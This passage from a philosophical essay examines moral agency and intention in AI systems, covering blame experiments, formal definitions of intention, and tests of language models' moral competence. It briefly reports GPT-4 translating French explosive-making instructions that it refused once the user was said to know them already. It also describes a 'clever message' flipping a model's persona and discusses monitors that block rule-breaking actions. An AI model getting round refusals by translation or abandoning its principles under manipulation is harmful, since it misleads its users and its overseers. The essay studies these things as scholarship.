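Another reason for caution is that telling participants a machine was responsible changed how much harm and intention they saw, as well as how wrong they thought the act was. Hidalgo and colleagues admit that using all three ratings in one equation requires a "heroic assumption". Participants also had to infer the intention themselves, whereas Cushman specified what his agents believed and wanted. Knobe's results suggest that moral judgment influences ratings of intention.

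The participants also rated how intentional the act was, not what the agent hoped to achieve by it. Ana and Ben both meant to deliver medicine, so the equation doesn't distinguish between them. It would be even less accurate for Cara. If people rated her act as harmless because her patient recovered, the negative coefficient for intention would make handing over the bottle deliberately seem better than doing it by accident, but Young's participants condemned people who did almost exactly what Cara did.

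### A machine that can plan

Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo tested whether the difference in how people judge humans and machines depends on what they think a machine's mind is like (*Why people judge humans differently from machines*, 2022). They had 625 participants from the United Kingdom read nine scenarios about Alice, who was either a person or a machine. Four descriptions of the machine varied its agency (the ability to plan and act) and its experience (the ability to feel).

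When the machine had more agency, people judged it more like a person, especially if it caused harm by accident. For a completely unintentional act by a machine with little agency, going from no harm to extreme harm raised the wrongness rating by 0.38. The increase was about 0.22 for a machine with more agency and 0.20 for a human. Describing the machine as able to feel made no consistent difference.

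Zhang and colleagues also conclude that people give more weight to a machine's intentions when it has more agency, but the evidence for this is weaker. They dropped a term from their equation that counted against this conclusion, because it was statistically significant in only one of their two analyses. With that term included, at a typical level of harm, agency barely changes the weight of intention in one analysis and reduces it in the other.

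These participants had only read a few sentences about Alice. Hidalgo and colleagues published their book before ChatGPT existed, when few people had held a long conversation with a machine. People who now give AI systems a day's work at a time may consider them much better at planning. If so, the findings about agency suggest that these people will judge the systems' accidents less harshly than the earlier participants judged machines' accidents, and more like a colleague's.

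### From how people judge to how they should

Hidalgo and colleagues stress that their book is about how people judge machines, not how they should. We need a further argument to draw conclusions about how people should judge, and philosophers could use the same experiments to argue for opposite conclusions.

Some findings look like evidence of bias. It is hard to see why Jenny should deserve less blame because her partner later picked up a different piece of hot metal. Kupfer and colleagues report that people occupied with another task judge accidents more harshly, even though they still recognise them as accidents. In another experiment, committed American partisans gave less weight to an excuse when the wrongdoer belonged to the other party.

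Patil, Calò and colleagues (2017), in *The behavioral and neural basis of empathic blame*, used brain scans to study why unintended harm affects moral judgment. They found that a brain network involved in empathy for pain helps to register the harm, and that differences in how active this network was at that stage were linked to differences in how severely people judged. Perhaps some of the blame that falls on Nagel's unlucky driver is really distress about the child. Smith gave a similar account of resentment.

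Finding the cause of a judgment doesn't show that it is mistaken. Empathy also helps people see what is wrong with torture. We can call its influence on blame a bias only if we already have some reason to think that unintended results don't affect what a person deserves. Brain scans can't provide that reason, though the arguments about moral luck may.

Other findings seem to support a mixed account, in which people use different evidence for different verdicts in a fairly systematic way. Kupfer and colleagues suggest that each kind of judgment has its own function: wrongness judgments identify bad intentions, punishment deters harm, and character judgments help predict what someone will do. In one study they cite, participants thought it right to kill one person to save several others but had a low opinion of someone who wanted to do it. They separated the act from the agent, much as Mill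 and Thomson recommended.

These experiments are good evidence that people don't use a single standard in ordinary moral judgment, but weaker evidence that a mixed account is correct. Punishing people for results may deter carelessness even if they don't deserve the punishment, as Smith's defence of the habit suggested. Judgments also vary between societies, so a philosopher who relies on the intuitions of people in Los Angeles needs a reason to prefer them to those of people on Yasawa.

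One way to decide which intuitions to trust is to see which ones people keep after comparing cases. Newman and Cain's participants judged doing some good for selfish reasons more favorably once they had considered the alternative of doing no good at all. When Kneer and Machery showed participants a lucky and an unlucky agent together, most judged the two equally wrong and equally blameworthy, though the outcome still affected punishment more than it affected these judgments. The extra blame people give an unlucky agent therefore seems to be a poor guide to what they believe on reflection, while the difference between how they assign blame and punishment seems more likely to persist.

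The same test would be useful for judgments of machines. A short description of Alice's abilities changed how harshly people judged her accidents, and Zhang and colleagues warn that a marketing team could use this to deflect criticism. That would be manipulation if the description were false, but people may have a good reason to judge a machine differently if it can plan and control what it does.

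## 2004 to 2026: whether a machine without aims can act well

The people in these experiments judged a machine more like a person when they thought it could plan. That makes sense if moral agents need minds, but *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (Floridi and Sanders, 2004) argues that they don't. Under the paper's "mind-less morality", a system is an agent if it changes its state in response to its surroundings (interactive), can also change its state without a stimulus (autonomous), and can change the rules for those changes, as a system does when it learns (adaptable). An agent is a moral agent if its actions can cause good or harm.

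In one example, Floridi and Sanders describe two agents who look after a hospital patient. Both take in information about her, choose treatments and revise their methods when a treatment fails. One agent kills her and the other cures her. One is human and the other is a machine, but the reader can't tell which from the description. Floridi and Sanders conclude that we have no good reason to call only one of them a moral agent.

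They define a good agent as one whose actions all stay within a limit that people choose. For an email filter, the limit might be a percentage of misfiled messages. A delivery robot could be good by this standard if fewer than 5% of its deliveries are late. The standard works less well for people. If the limit allowed no late deliveries, Ana would count as evil because her van broke down, while Cara's accidental cure would be well within the limit.

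Floridi and Sanders can reply that being the source of some good is different from being responsible for it, and that they are not trying to say who deserves credit. A search-and-rescue dog that finds a lost child is the source of something good, even if the dog thinks it is playing a game. They concede that it would be ridiculous to praise or blame software. Their view is less radical than it sounds, because most people who deny that a robot is a moral agent mean that it lacks the kind of responsibility Floridi and Sanders set aside.

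Their view also has the odd result that agency depends on how closely we look. In the 1960s Donald Michie described Menace, a machine made of matchboxes and beads that learns to play noughts and crosses. Each box represents a position and each bead a possible move. After a loss, the operator removes a bead for each move the machine made, and after a win he adds some. An observer who watches many games sees a player that adapts. If he also looks inside the boxes, he finds only a fixed rule for moving beads, so at that level Menace isn't an agent. *A study and evaluation of the Mindless Morality theory*, a 2026 paper from the University of Tehran, criticises this dependence on the level of description. The criticism seems right if agency is supposed to matter morally, because Ben doesn't stop being an agent when a neuroscientist scans his brain.

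### Moor's four grades

The philosopher James Moor thought machines could be ethical in different ways, and distinguished four grades in 2006. Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, illustrates them:

- An ethical impact agent has good or bad effects, whether or not anyone intended them. Robot camel jockeys in Qatar reduced the demand for enslaved boys to ride the camels.
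- An implicit ethical agent has safeguards built in, like a cash machine that checks the customer's balance and pays out the right amount.
- An explicit ethical agent can identify ethically relevant information and work out what to do, even when principles conflict.
- A full ethical agent also has consciousness, free will and intentionality, as normal human adults do.

The delivery robot is an ethical impact agent. If its makers gave it an alarm that sounds when the medicine gets too warm, it is an implicit ethical agent too.

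Moor was most interested in explicit agents, which he describes as acting "from ethics, not merely according to ethics". He doesn't think they need consciousness. He points out that a chess program isn't conscious but still plays chess, because it gets the information it needs and processes it well. But a good chess move is equally good whatever produced it. Kant's shopkeeper also does the right thing, and the dispute is about whether he does it from the right motive. The chess program shows that a machine without consciousness might reliably do what is right, but not that it could do so from ethics.

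Moor also considers the objection that robots lack free will. He suspects people think ethics requires free will because humans have to resist temptation, and he asks why robots couldn't be more like angels, with no temptations to resist. Kant would agree that a good will needs no temptations. But the delivery robot has no temptations because it has no desires at all, and that doesn't give it a good will.

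### The makers' intentions

Johnson (2006) argues in *Computer systems* that computers belong to the moral world but are not moral agents. She accepts the traditional account, on which an action requires an agent whose mental states cause an outward movement, which then affects someone who can be helped or harmed. Computers can produce the movement and the effect, but she argues that they have no mental states, and in particular no "intending to act".

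Johnson explains this kind of intending with a story about two men, John and Jack, who have the same beliefs and desires about Mary. Both think Mary is about to do something terrible, want to stop her, and have a gun at hand. Only John forms the intention to stop her, and he shoots. Johnson thinks this difference comes from the men's freedom, which she admits is somewhat mysterious.

Computers carry the intentions of the people who make and use them. Johnson compares them to a landmine that kills a child years after a war. Neither the designer nor the soldiers who laid it meant to kill that child, but their intentions explain why it was in the field and why it exploded, so it would be a mistake to treat the explosion as a natural event like a rockfall. In her view the designer, the user and the artefact act together, and we should evaluate all three.

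Johnson says the same about a program that breaks into computers and gets better at it with practice. It learns as its programmers designed it to. If they can't predict what it will do, they are taking a risk with other people's computers, and its unpredictability doesn't make it an agent. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "agentic tool" for a similar idea. Such a tool can pursue goals with some independence, but its objectives still depend on human design and use.

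This account is convincing for a robot that follows a route, because the robot carries out the plan of somebody who wanted the patient to get his medicine or wanted to be paid for bringing it. It is less convincing as an argument about every possible machine. Parents can raise a child to be a doctor, and she can still intend to heal people. Johnson would say that the child is free. But Johnson also says that we have "no way of knowing" whether the unpredictability of computers resembles human freedom, and this uncertainty doesn't support her conclusion that computers can never be moral agents.

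### Acting for the right reasons

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued against autonomous weapons in 2015, partly on the grounds that nobody can reduce moral judgment to rules, so nobody can program a machine to have it. Semler replies in *Moral Agency without Consciousness* (2025) that this is an objection to one way of programming machines, because a machine need not follow a moral rulebook. The reply is stronger now that engineers train many systems on examples instead of writing rules for them.

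Their other argument is that even a machine with perfect judgment wouldn't act for the right reasons. They imagine a racist who joins the army in a just war because he longs to kill people of the enemy's ethnicity. He obeys the laws of war and kills only people a good soldier might also have killed, but something still seems wrong with sending him. A machine wouldn't act for the reasons that justify the killing either.

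But the racist may trouble us because of his hatred, and a machine has none. A soldier who feels nothing about killing and just follows orders is more like a machine. Some people would object to sending him too, perhaps because they think a killer owes at least some serious thought to anyone he kills. That worry doesn't apply as easily to medicine, since a patient has no obvious complaint if the machine that brought his cure never thought about him.

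Carissa Véliz's 2021 objection applies to helpful machines as well as lethal ones. In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary being that behaves exactly like a person but feels nothing. According to Semler, Véliz calls algorithms "moral zombies" and argues that without sentience, the capacity to feel, they can't be autonomous or respond to reasons. When people consider doing something, they imagine the pleasure or pain it might cause, and this moves them. Véliz thinks a moral agent must have some sense of what pleasure and pain are, though it needn't have felt every kind of pain.

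On this view, neither Ben nor the robot earns credit, but only Ben could have cared about the patient, because he knows what it is like to be ill.

### The man who turns on radios

Whether or not an agent needs feelings, it needs more than a tendency to produce good results. In a 1993 essay, Warren Quinn imagined a man who is disposed to turn on a radio whenever he sees that it is off. He doesn't want to hear music or the news, and he sees nothing good about the radio being on. Quinn argued that this disposition gives him no reason to turn on radios, though some theories of desire imply that it does.

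Suppose another man is in the same sort of state about medicine. When he learns that someone is ill, he takes them a dose, but he sees no point in it. Unlike a plank, he does have an aim in a thin sense. If the front door is locked, he tries the back, and we would naturally say that he is trying to deliver the medicine. But he has no idea why the delivery is worth making.

It is less clear that he is trying to help. Quinn's man would presumably turn on a radio next to a sleeping baby. If the medicine man would bring a dose to someone who had already recovered or was allergic to it, then he aims only at delivering medicine, and any help he gives is a by-product. But suppose he checks for allergies, turns back if the patient recovers, and looks for a doctor when the medicine runs out. The more he adjusts to the patient's needs, the odder it is to insist that he sees no point in what he does.

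Some philosophers would say that caring about a patient is just having enough dispositions like these. Quinn would answer that however many urges the man has, he has a reason to help only if something about helping seems good to him. A simple delivery robot meets neither standard, since it would carry poison along the same route. A more capable machine could meet the first but not the second, because engineers can give it the dispositions without settling whether anything seems good to it.

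### Moral agency without feeling

Semler's reply to Véliz is that moral agency needs several capacities, and that none of them needs consciousness, meaning subjective experience. She discusses four.

Intentional action requires beliefs and desires. A woman who takes her passport to Zurich believes that Switzerland is a country, but she needn't feel anything to believe this. Someone can also want a marker to write on a whiteboard without feeling a craving for it.

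Semler also argues that an agent that has never felt pain can have moral concepts, just as a blind person can have the concept of red. Such an agent could know that people in pain want it to stop, that pain changes how they act, and that causing it is bad. Semler thinks this is enough for the agent to know its obligations.

The agent must also respond to moral reasons. If the short way home would injure a bystander, it has to notice this, count it against going that way, and be able to change its route. Finally, it needs moral understanding, which Semler, following Alison Hills, describes as a set of abilities, such as following someone's explanation of why an act is wrong, giving an explanation in one's own words, and drawing the right conclusion about a similar case. These abilities require reasoning, but it isn't obvious that they require feeling. They are much of what the man with the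 radios lacks, since he couldn't explain why a radio should be on.

Semler argues that understanding doesn't depend on experience. She points out that people who have never been refugees can understand why it matters morally that someone is one, and that we can know it is wrong to hurt an octopus without being able to imagine what its pain is like. As she admits, these examples involve people who have felt something. They show that we can understand without particular experiences, but they may not show that we can understand without any. Someone who has seen many shades of blue may be able to imagine a missing one, but it doesn't follow that someone who has never seen any colour could.

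Semler therefore asks her opponents what feeling a little pain would add if an agent already knew that pain is bad. Véliz could ask how such an agent would know this, except by taking other people's word for it. But taking someone's word may be enough, as it seemed to be for the nurse who acted on a wise friend's advice.

Véliz might also say that without feelings nothing would move the agent to act. Semler answers that the agent could still want other people to be well off, and that it might even have more such desires than selfish ones, because satisfying the selfish ones would give it no pleasure. An agent without feelings couldn't be acting to relieve its own distress, as Mandeville suspected the baby's rescuer was, but it might still have other selfish aims, such as gaining power.

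Semler's doctoral thesis, *On Artificial Moral Agency* (2025), which Véliz co-supervised, argues that existing AI systems have no mental states, so they don't act intentionally and at best produce moral behaviour. Semler also distinguishes agents whose actions can be wrong from agents who can be responsible for them, and thinks current systems are neither.

### Holding to a principle when it doesn't pay

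The philosopher John Rawls thought that a person must be able to understand and apply principles of justice, and to act from them "and not merely in accordance with" them, a phrase that echoes Kant on duty. Acting from principles seems to require a certain inner life, but Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) argue in *Artificial Persons* that it doesn't.

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar ask why Rawls distinguished between acting from a principle and merely complying with it. He was worried about citizens who follow fair rules while it suits them but would abandon the rules as soon as they had the power to. These citizens threaten a just society because their compliance is fragile, whatever they feel about it. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar conclude that to act from a principle is to be disposed to keep to it in a wide range of circumstances, including when breaking it would be advantageous. A machine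 without feelings could have this disposition. Researchers could also test for it, for example by simulating a vote and checking whether the machine applies the same principles in the majority as in the minority.

This account is right about Ben, who would leave the medicine in a ditch for enough money, and about Arpaly's shopkeeper, who is honest only because honesty is always profitable in his world.

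A vending machine seems to meet this standard, since nobody can bribe it. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar can reply that Rawls's definition also requires understanding and applying principles, and the machine does neither. A harder case is one of the mechanisms they suggest, software that monitors a system and blocks any proposed action that would break the rules. Suppose Ben's employer sends someone to ride in the van and hand back every bribe. Ben's deliveries would become very dependable, but he would be no more principled than before.

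Howells-Whitaker and Lazar could say that a machine's monitor is part of the agent, like a conscience. That might be true if the rest of the system took the monitor's objections as reasons, but not if it kept proposing to sell the medicine and the monitor kept stopping it. They also suggest looking inside a system to see whether the principles actually guide it. This seems necessary because, although reliability is good evidence that someone acts from a principle, the principle must also explain the reliability.

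They don't think current systems have the capacities Rawls described, or that later systems will develop them by accident. Someone would have to design a system to have them.

### Conformity and degrees of agency

Niccum (2025), in *AI can imitate morality without actually possessing it, new philosophy study finds*, describes Oluwaseun Damilola Sanwoolu's argument that AI systems could behave as a person following Kant would, even though they don't meet his standards for moral agency. Sanwoolu argues that the transformer, the design behind most language models, is sensitive enough to context to perform some of the functions of practical judgment in people. On her account, a system could therefore form maxims that take account of the morally important facts. She compares such a system to a child who learns honesty by copying honest adults.

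In Kant's terms, such a system's conduct would have legality without morality, like the shopkeeper's. That is a reasonable goal for engineers. Talk of the system's maxims needs care, though, because a system that writes down an admirable principle may not have used it to decide what to do. The comparison with children is imperfect, because we expect children to grow out of copying and understand for themselves why honesty matters.

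Others doubt that a single line separates agents from everything else. In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung rates systems on five dimensions, and one system can score higher than another on some and lower on others. If the delivery robot can steer around obstacles but doesn't learn, the dimensions apply to it roughly as follows.

| Dimension | What it involves | The delivery robot |
| --- | --- | --- |
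| Goal-directedness | Seeking some state despite disturbances | Some |
| Autonomy | Starting its own behaviour and learning about the world | Little |
| Efficacy | Affecting the world without someone else's help | A good deal |
| Planning | Learning that one step is useful for a later one | None |
| Intentionality | Acting for reasons | None |

In Dung's minimal sense, a system has a goal if describing it as having that goal helps us predict or understand what it does, so even bacteria have goals. Acting for reasons requires much more. Dung thinks a system could do so if it had beliefs and could reflect on its reasons and then endorse or reject them, though he leaves open whether there are other ways.

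This describes the robot better than saying it has no aims. It has an aim in the sense that a bacterium does, but no reason for pursuing it. But moral credit depends mainly on the last row of the table, and a high score in the other rows can't make up for a zero there. A robot that planned a month of deliveries brilliantly could deserve no more credit than one that managed a single street.

### A model that plays a character

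Language models are AI systems that engineers train first to continue text and then to act as assistants or agents. Unlike the delivery robot, a language model can say that it wants to help and give good reasons for helping. In *Role play with large language models* (2023), Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds suggest thinking of the model as playing a character. Given a conversation with a helpful assistant, it produces what such an assistant might say next.

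They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person playing it picks an object and then answers questions about it, but a model may answer without having picked one. If we ask the model to reveal the object and then rerun that step, it may name a different object that fits all its previous answers equally well. Similarly, the conversation so far may narrow the range of characters the model could play without fixing a single one.

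Suppose such a model runs a dispatch office and sends out a van, and its stated reason is that a patient needs his medicine by nightfall. An actor who plays a doctor might want only applause, while the doctor he plays wants to save a life. The model may have no desires of its own. In that case the aim of helping the patient exists, but it belongs to the dispatcher the model is playing and not to the model. Unlike in a play, the patient and the medicine are real, and the medicine arrives. A character with bad aims could do real harm in the same way.

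The account explains why a model's apparent aims can change so quickly. If a clever message could turn the caring dispatcher into one who sells medicine to the highest bidder, the model would fail Howells-Whitaker and Lazar's test. But if it played the caring dispatcher in every conversation and under any pressure, it would be harder to say what was missing. People also grow into roles. If Hume's ungrateful man came to feel gratitude by acting grateful, nobody would attribute the feeling to a character he was playing.

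### What they would say about the robot's delivery

All these writers could agree that the robot's delivery had a good result, and none has to give the robot credit. They differ over whether the delivery was a right act and whether a more capable machine could earn credit. Most don't discuss such cases, so the table gives what their views seem to imply.

| View | Did the robot do a right act? | Could a better machine earn credit? |
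| --- | --- | --- |
| Floridi and Sanders | It did a good one, if it can learn | Only with the right mental states |
| Moor | It acted in accordance with ethics at most | Perhaps, as a full ethical agent |
| Johnson | Only together with its makers and users | No |
| Purves, Jenkins and Strawser | No, it had no reasons | No |
| Véliz | No, it isn't a moral agent | Only if it could feel |
| Semler | No, it behaved but didn't act | Yes |
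| Howells-Whitaker and Lazar | It complied with a principle at most | Yes, if it acted from principle |
| Sanwoolu | It conformed to duty at most | Not without moral agency |
| Dung | It acted, but not for a reason | Perhaps, if it acted for reasons |
| Role play | It played no character | Unclear whether the model or the character would |

Even if the robot didn't act, the person who sent it did, and we can ask whether sending it was right. For a single delivery it was, since the robot was a good way to get the medicine there. The question is harder if a machine also decides which patients get medicine first. Semler argues that it is wrong to delegate moral decisions to AI systems, even accurate and reliable ones, because this replaces moral actions with mere behaviour. Moor thought that after a disaster such as Hurricane Katrina, robots might one day decide whom to help first more competently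 and fairly than people do.

Semler identifies a real loss, since nobody would have weighed one patient's need against another's and taken responsibility for the choice. But if the machine's decisions would save more patients and be just as fair, it is hard to see why some of those patients should die so that a person can choose. The people who decide to use the machine can still take responsibility for that decision, and their reason for it can be that patients need medicine.

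## 2018 to 2026: telling an AI system's purpose from its output

A hospital that lets an AI system decide which patients get medicine first will want to know what the system is trying to do, if anything. The hospital can easily record the system's decisions, but Kant's doubt about human motives applies here too, because very different aims can lead to the same decision. Since 2018, computer scientists have proposed definitions of intention exact enough to apply to software, and tests of what produces good behaviour.

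### If the result were certain anyway

People usually stop working for something once they know they will get it anyway. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who waters her plants to make them grow and would stop if she knew they would grow without her watering them.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, had already built a definition on this idea. Suppose an agent does *a* when she could have done *b*. Let *EU*(*a*) be the expected utility of *a*, meaning the value she places on each possible result, weighted by how probable she thinks it is. She intends to affect a set of results *O* if two conditions hold:

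1. *EU*(*a*) ≤ *EU*(*b*, with *O* fixed as *a* would have left it)
2. No smaller set of results within *O* meets the first condition.

She would have no reason to prefer *a* if the results in *O* would be the same whatever she did, and *O* includes only what is needed to make this true.

Suppose Ben values his fee at 50, driving at −10, and the patient's recovery at 0. Delivering the medicine is then worth 40 to him, and staying at home is worth 0. If he were certain to get the fee anyway, staying at home would be worth 50 and he would stay, so he intends to get the fee. If the patient were certain to recover anyway but Ben still had to drive to earn the fee, staying at home would still be worth 0 and he would go, so the recovery is a side effect.

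The table adds Ana, who cares mostly about the patient, and two couriers with mixed motives, Gus and Hana. Gus and Hana value the same things to the same degree, but Hana has a much harder drive.

| | Ben | Ana | Gus | Hana |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Value of the recovery | 0 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Value of the fee | 50 | 5 | 50 | 50 |
| Cost of driving | 10 | 10 | 10 | 80 |
| **Delivering** | 40 | 55 | 100 | 30 |
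| Staying home, recovery certain | 0 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Staying home, fee certain | 50 | 5 | 50 | 50 |
| Staying home, both certain | 50 | 65 | 110 | 110 |
| **Intends** | Fee | Recovery | Both | Both |

Gus's case shows why the definition has to consider sets of results. He would still go if just the recovery were certain, or just the fee, so testing one result at a time would imply that he intends neither. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner make the same point with a man who plants a bomb to kill two people but would also plant it to kill either one alone.

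The results also match Broad's way of sorting motives. Ana likes the fee, but it wouldn't have been enough to make her go, so her motive is unmixed. Gus would have gone for either reason alone, while Hana needed both. The definition separates Gus from Hana because she would stay at home if either result were certain anyway, and he would stay only if both were.

### What the formula leaves open

This definition separates intended results from side effects, but not ends from means. Suppose the town starts paying Ben only if the patient recovers. If the patient were certain to recover anyway, Ben would be certain of his fee and would stay at home. By the definition, he now intends the recovery, though he is no kinder than before. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give an agent no praise for a good result that she didn't intend. That is right for Ben under his old contract, but by their formula he would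 deserve praise under the new one. To distinguish him from Ana, we would have to promise him the fee whether or not the patient recovered, and see if he still set out.

The definition also depends on which alternatives we consider. In one of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. He intends both results if the alternative is having no job, but he intends only to impress his girlfriend if the alternative is a job that pays the same and would please his parents instead. This seems reasonable, since we often ask why someone did one thing rather than another, but it means there may be no complete list of what he intended.

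A more serious difficulty is how finely to divide the results. In Thomson's Loop case, the diverted trolley stops only because it hits the man on the side track. If we treat hitting him and killing him as separate results, the bystander intends only to hit him. If we treat them as one result, she intends to kill him. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think the second description suits someone who can't imagine hitting the man without killing him. This is Bennett's problem of closeness again. The formula makes the disagreement easier to locate but doesn't resolve it.

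Ward and colleagues found another fault in the 2018 definition. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner add that an agent intends the best of the possible results she is trying to affect. Suppose an app picks videos and gets a reward whenever its user watches. The best result for the app is that the user falls asleep with a video playing, but the app can't make him fall asleep. Under the definition, the case where he falls asleep is the only one in which the app intends him to watch, and it is also the only one in which the app's choice of video makes no difference.

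Ward and colleagues therefore fix a result only in particular circumstances. They compare the agent's policy π, its rule for what to do in each situation, with another policy π′. The agent intends the results *Y* in circumstances *W* if

*E*(*U* | π) ≤ *E*(*U* | π′, with *Y* fixed in *W* as π would have left it)

where *E*(*U*) is expected utility and both *Y* and *W* are as small as possible. The sleeping user would leave the video playing under any policy, so his case drops out of *W*. The app intends him to watch when he is awake and its choice makes a difference.

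Both definitions use the agent's own beliefs. Cara therefore intended the death she expected when she handed over the bottle, and not the cure.

### Using the definition on a machine

Nobody can simply look up an AI system's utilities, so Ward and colleagues also give a version that relies only on behaviour. Let Γ(*M*) be what the agent does in situation *M*, and let *M*′ be the same situation with some result already certain. The agent intended that result if

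Γ(*M*) ≠ Γ(*M*′)

and, as before, the result belongs to a set with nothing unnecessary in it. Ward and colleagues prove that the two versions agree for an agent that always acts in the best way for its goals and changes course only when it gains by doing so.

The video game CoinRun, in which the player collects a coin, is a good illustration. In the training levels the coin was always at the far right, and an agent trained on them seemed to be trying to get the coin. But it still ran to the right-hand end when researchers put a coin directly in front of it, so it had never intended to get the coin. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, stopped heading for the end once it had one. By the same test, a delivery robot that still drives its route when the patient already has the medicine doesn't intend the patient to have it.

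The test is harder to use on a language model, because researchers usually make a result certain by telling the model about it, and that extra sentence can have other effects. Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4, a model released in 2023, to translate French instructions for making an explosive, and it did. When they added that the user already knew how to make the explosive, GPT-4 refused. Applied mechanically, the test implies that GPT-4 had been trying to teach the user. A more likely explanation is that naming the explosive in English led the model to recognise what the text was about, or to give more weight to avoiding harm.

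Ward and colleagues also admit that the behavioural version could attribute intentions to a very broad range of systems, since it covers anything that adapts. It can show that a system has an aim in the minimal sense that a bacterium has one, but not whether the system sees any point in what it is doing.

### Making help more expensive

We can also test someone's motives by making them harder to act on. *Doing the right thing for the right reason* (Mao, Reinecke and colleagues, 2023) begins with a volunteer who, like Newman and Cain's, helps at a charity to impress a date. If he stops coming when the date moves to another branch, that suggests he came because of the date. If he keeps coming, even as the shifts get longer, he appears to care about the work.

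Mao and colleagues built a simple computer world to try this on artificial agents. A tall agent can pick fruit from trees and shrubs, and can eat all of it. A short agent can't reach the trees, often fails to pick fruit from the shrubs, and can digest only yellow fruit. The tall agent can't tell yellow fruit from red. To help, it has to notice which fruit the short agent is trying to get, pick it, and drop it for the short agent to eat.

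The researchers put a desert between the yellow fruit and the red so that the tall agent would have to give up more food to help. The agent can't eat while it crosses, so it misses more meals when the desert is wider. The researchers trained the agents with deserts up to 15 squares wide and tested them with deserts up to 20 squares wide, so the agents had to adapt to larger losses than they had faced in training.

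They trained three tall agents, which differed in how much they lost by getting ahead of their partners. At each moment, a tall agent's reward was

*r*′ = *r* − β × max(*T* − *S*, 0)

where *r* is its reward from eating, and *T* and *S* are the recent rewards of the tall and short agents. The weight β was 0.75 for agent A, 0.5 for agent B and 0.25 for agent C. As the desert grew, A kept helping more than B did, and C stopped helping altogether.

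The three agents ranked in the expected order, but Mao and colleagues drew no conclusion about their moral cognition. An agent may keep helping at a high cost because it cares about helping, or because it adjusts poorly to costs of any kind. To tell these apart, researchers also need to raise the cost of something morally neutral. Suppose one courier will drive 20 miles to bring a patient medicine and 20 miles to get a particular sandwich, while another will drive 10 miles for the patient and one mile for the sandwich. The second courier gives better evidence of caring about the patient, despite driving less far for him, because that courier will go much further for the patient than for the sandwich. Mao and colleagues hadn't run this comparison, and they doubted that their agents would behave differently if the short agent were removed.

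Even with a neutral comparison, the test wouldn't settle what kind of concern an agent has. The penalty in the formula shrinks if the short agent eats more or if the tall agent eats less. An agent trained on this formula might be like Mandeville's rescuer, who saves the baby to spare himself pain. Butler's reply suggests also testing whether the tall agent would take an easy way to remove the penalty without helping anyone.

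The test could mislead in the other direction too. Ben would cross a very wide desert for a large enough fee, so the test works only if the researchers know what else the agent stands to gain. Mao and colleagues knew because they had written the reward themselves, but nobody can determine a language model's concern for others from a single number.

### Changing the facts of the case

Researchers usually test a language model's moral judgment by giving it a story and comparing its answer with a person's. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar criticise this focus on matching human judgments. A model's answer could match a person's because the model responds to the right considerations, or because its training data included thousands of similar stories and their answers.

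In *Nature*, Haas, Bridgers and colleagues (2026) use the term "facsimile problem" for the possibility that a model may imitate moral reasoning without understanding it. They distinguish moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is producing them because of the morally relevant considerations. This is much like Kant's distinction between acting in conformity with duty and acting from duty, except that competence doesn't require a good will, since someone who understands why lying is wrong may still lie.

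Haas and colleagues recommend adversarial tests, which are meant to catch a model that is only imitating. Some use situations so strange that the model is unlikely to have read about them. According to UAB Reporter (2026), a university news site that interviewed co-author Joshua May, their example involves artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother.

Another kind of test changes one detail at a time. Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong, but it may be fine if the lie protects a surprise party. The day of the week makes no difference, so a competent model should change its answer only when the party is added. A hospital could test its dispatcher in this way by checking that a patient moves up the list when he is described as sicker, but keeps his place when only his name is changed.

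Existing models have sometimes failed easier tests than these. Haas and colleagues cite a case in which models gave opposite answers to the same question depending on whether it was multiple-choice or short-answer. This is good evidence that something irrelevant affected the answers. Passing such a test is weaker evidence of competence, because a model might be consistent for the wrong reason. Ron, Arpaly's extremist, for example, could be perfectly consistent in applying his principle about whom not to kill.

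In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) tested the ability to notice which facts matter morally. Published test cases hardly require this skill, because they usually leave out irrelevant details and use words such as "steal" that show the reader which facts matter. Kilov and colleagues compared six language models with members of the public on 12 such cases. They then wrote 12 new cases that buried the important facts among irrelevant details and avoided morally loaded words. In each experiment, almost 600 people judged pairs of answers without being told which came from a model.

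On the published cases, four of the six models were better than the human answers at identifying the morally important features. The best, GPT-4o, would win about 58 per cent of direct comparisons. On the new cases, none of the models was significantly better and three were significantly worse. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had beaten the human answers on the published cases, would win only about 41 per cent of comparisons on the new ones.

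Noise may not be the only cause of this reversal. The new cases were also absent from the models' training data, and most judges in the second experiment lived in Britain, while most in the first lived in the United States and Canada. In both experiments, Kilov and colleagues chose the best of several human answers but used each model's first answer. Professional philosophers did no better than the public on the new cases, which might mean that philosophical training doesn't help with everyday dilemmas, or that the judges couldn't recognise when it did.

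### Lists of reasons

Seth Lazar, who worked on that study, later argued that researchers had become too pessimistic. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) responds mainly to a different test, *MoReBench* (2025), which scores a model's discussion of a dilemma against a list of points that philosophers thought a good discussion should cover. Even the best models missed many of these points.

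Zhu and Lazar thought this comparison was unfair, because the philosophers had written checklists and the models had written answers. A good answer doesn't mention everything that might be relevant. They asked models to write checklists too, and used an automated judge to count how many of the philosophers' points appeared in them.

| Model | Points covered in its checklist | Score for its ordinary answer |
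| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2% |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 86.2% | 53.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9% |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 81.2% | 54.4% |

Points found only in the models' lists also outnumbered points found only in the philosophers' lists by more than two to one. MoReBench requires the lists to be general, but 44 per cent of the philosophers' lists broke this rule. When Zhu and Lazar rewrote those lists to follow it, the models' scores rose by an average of 18.4 points.

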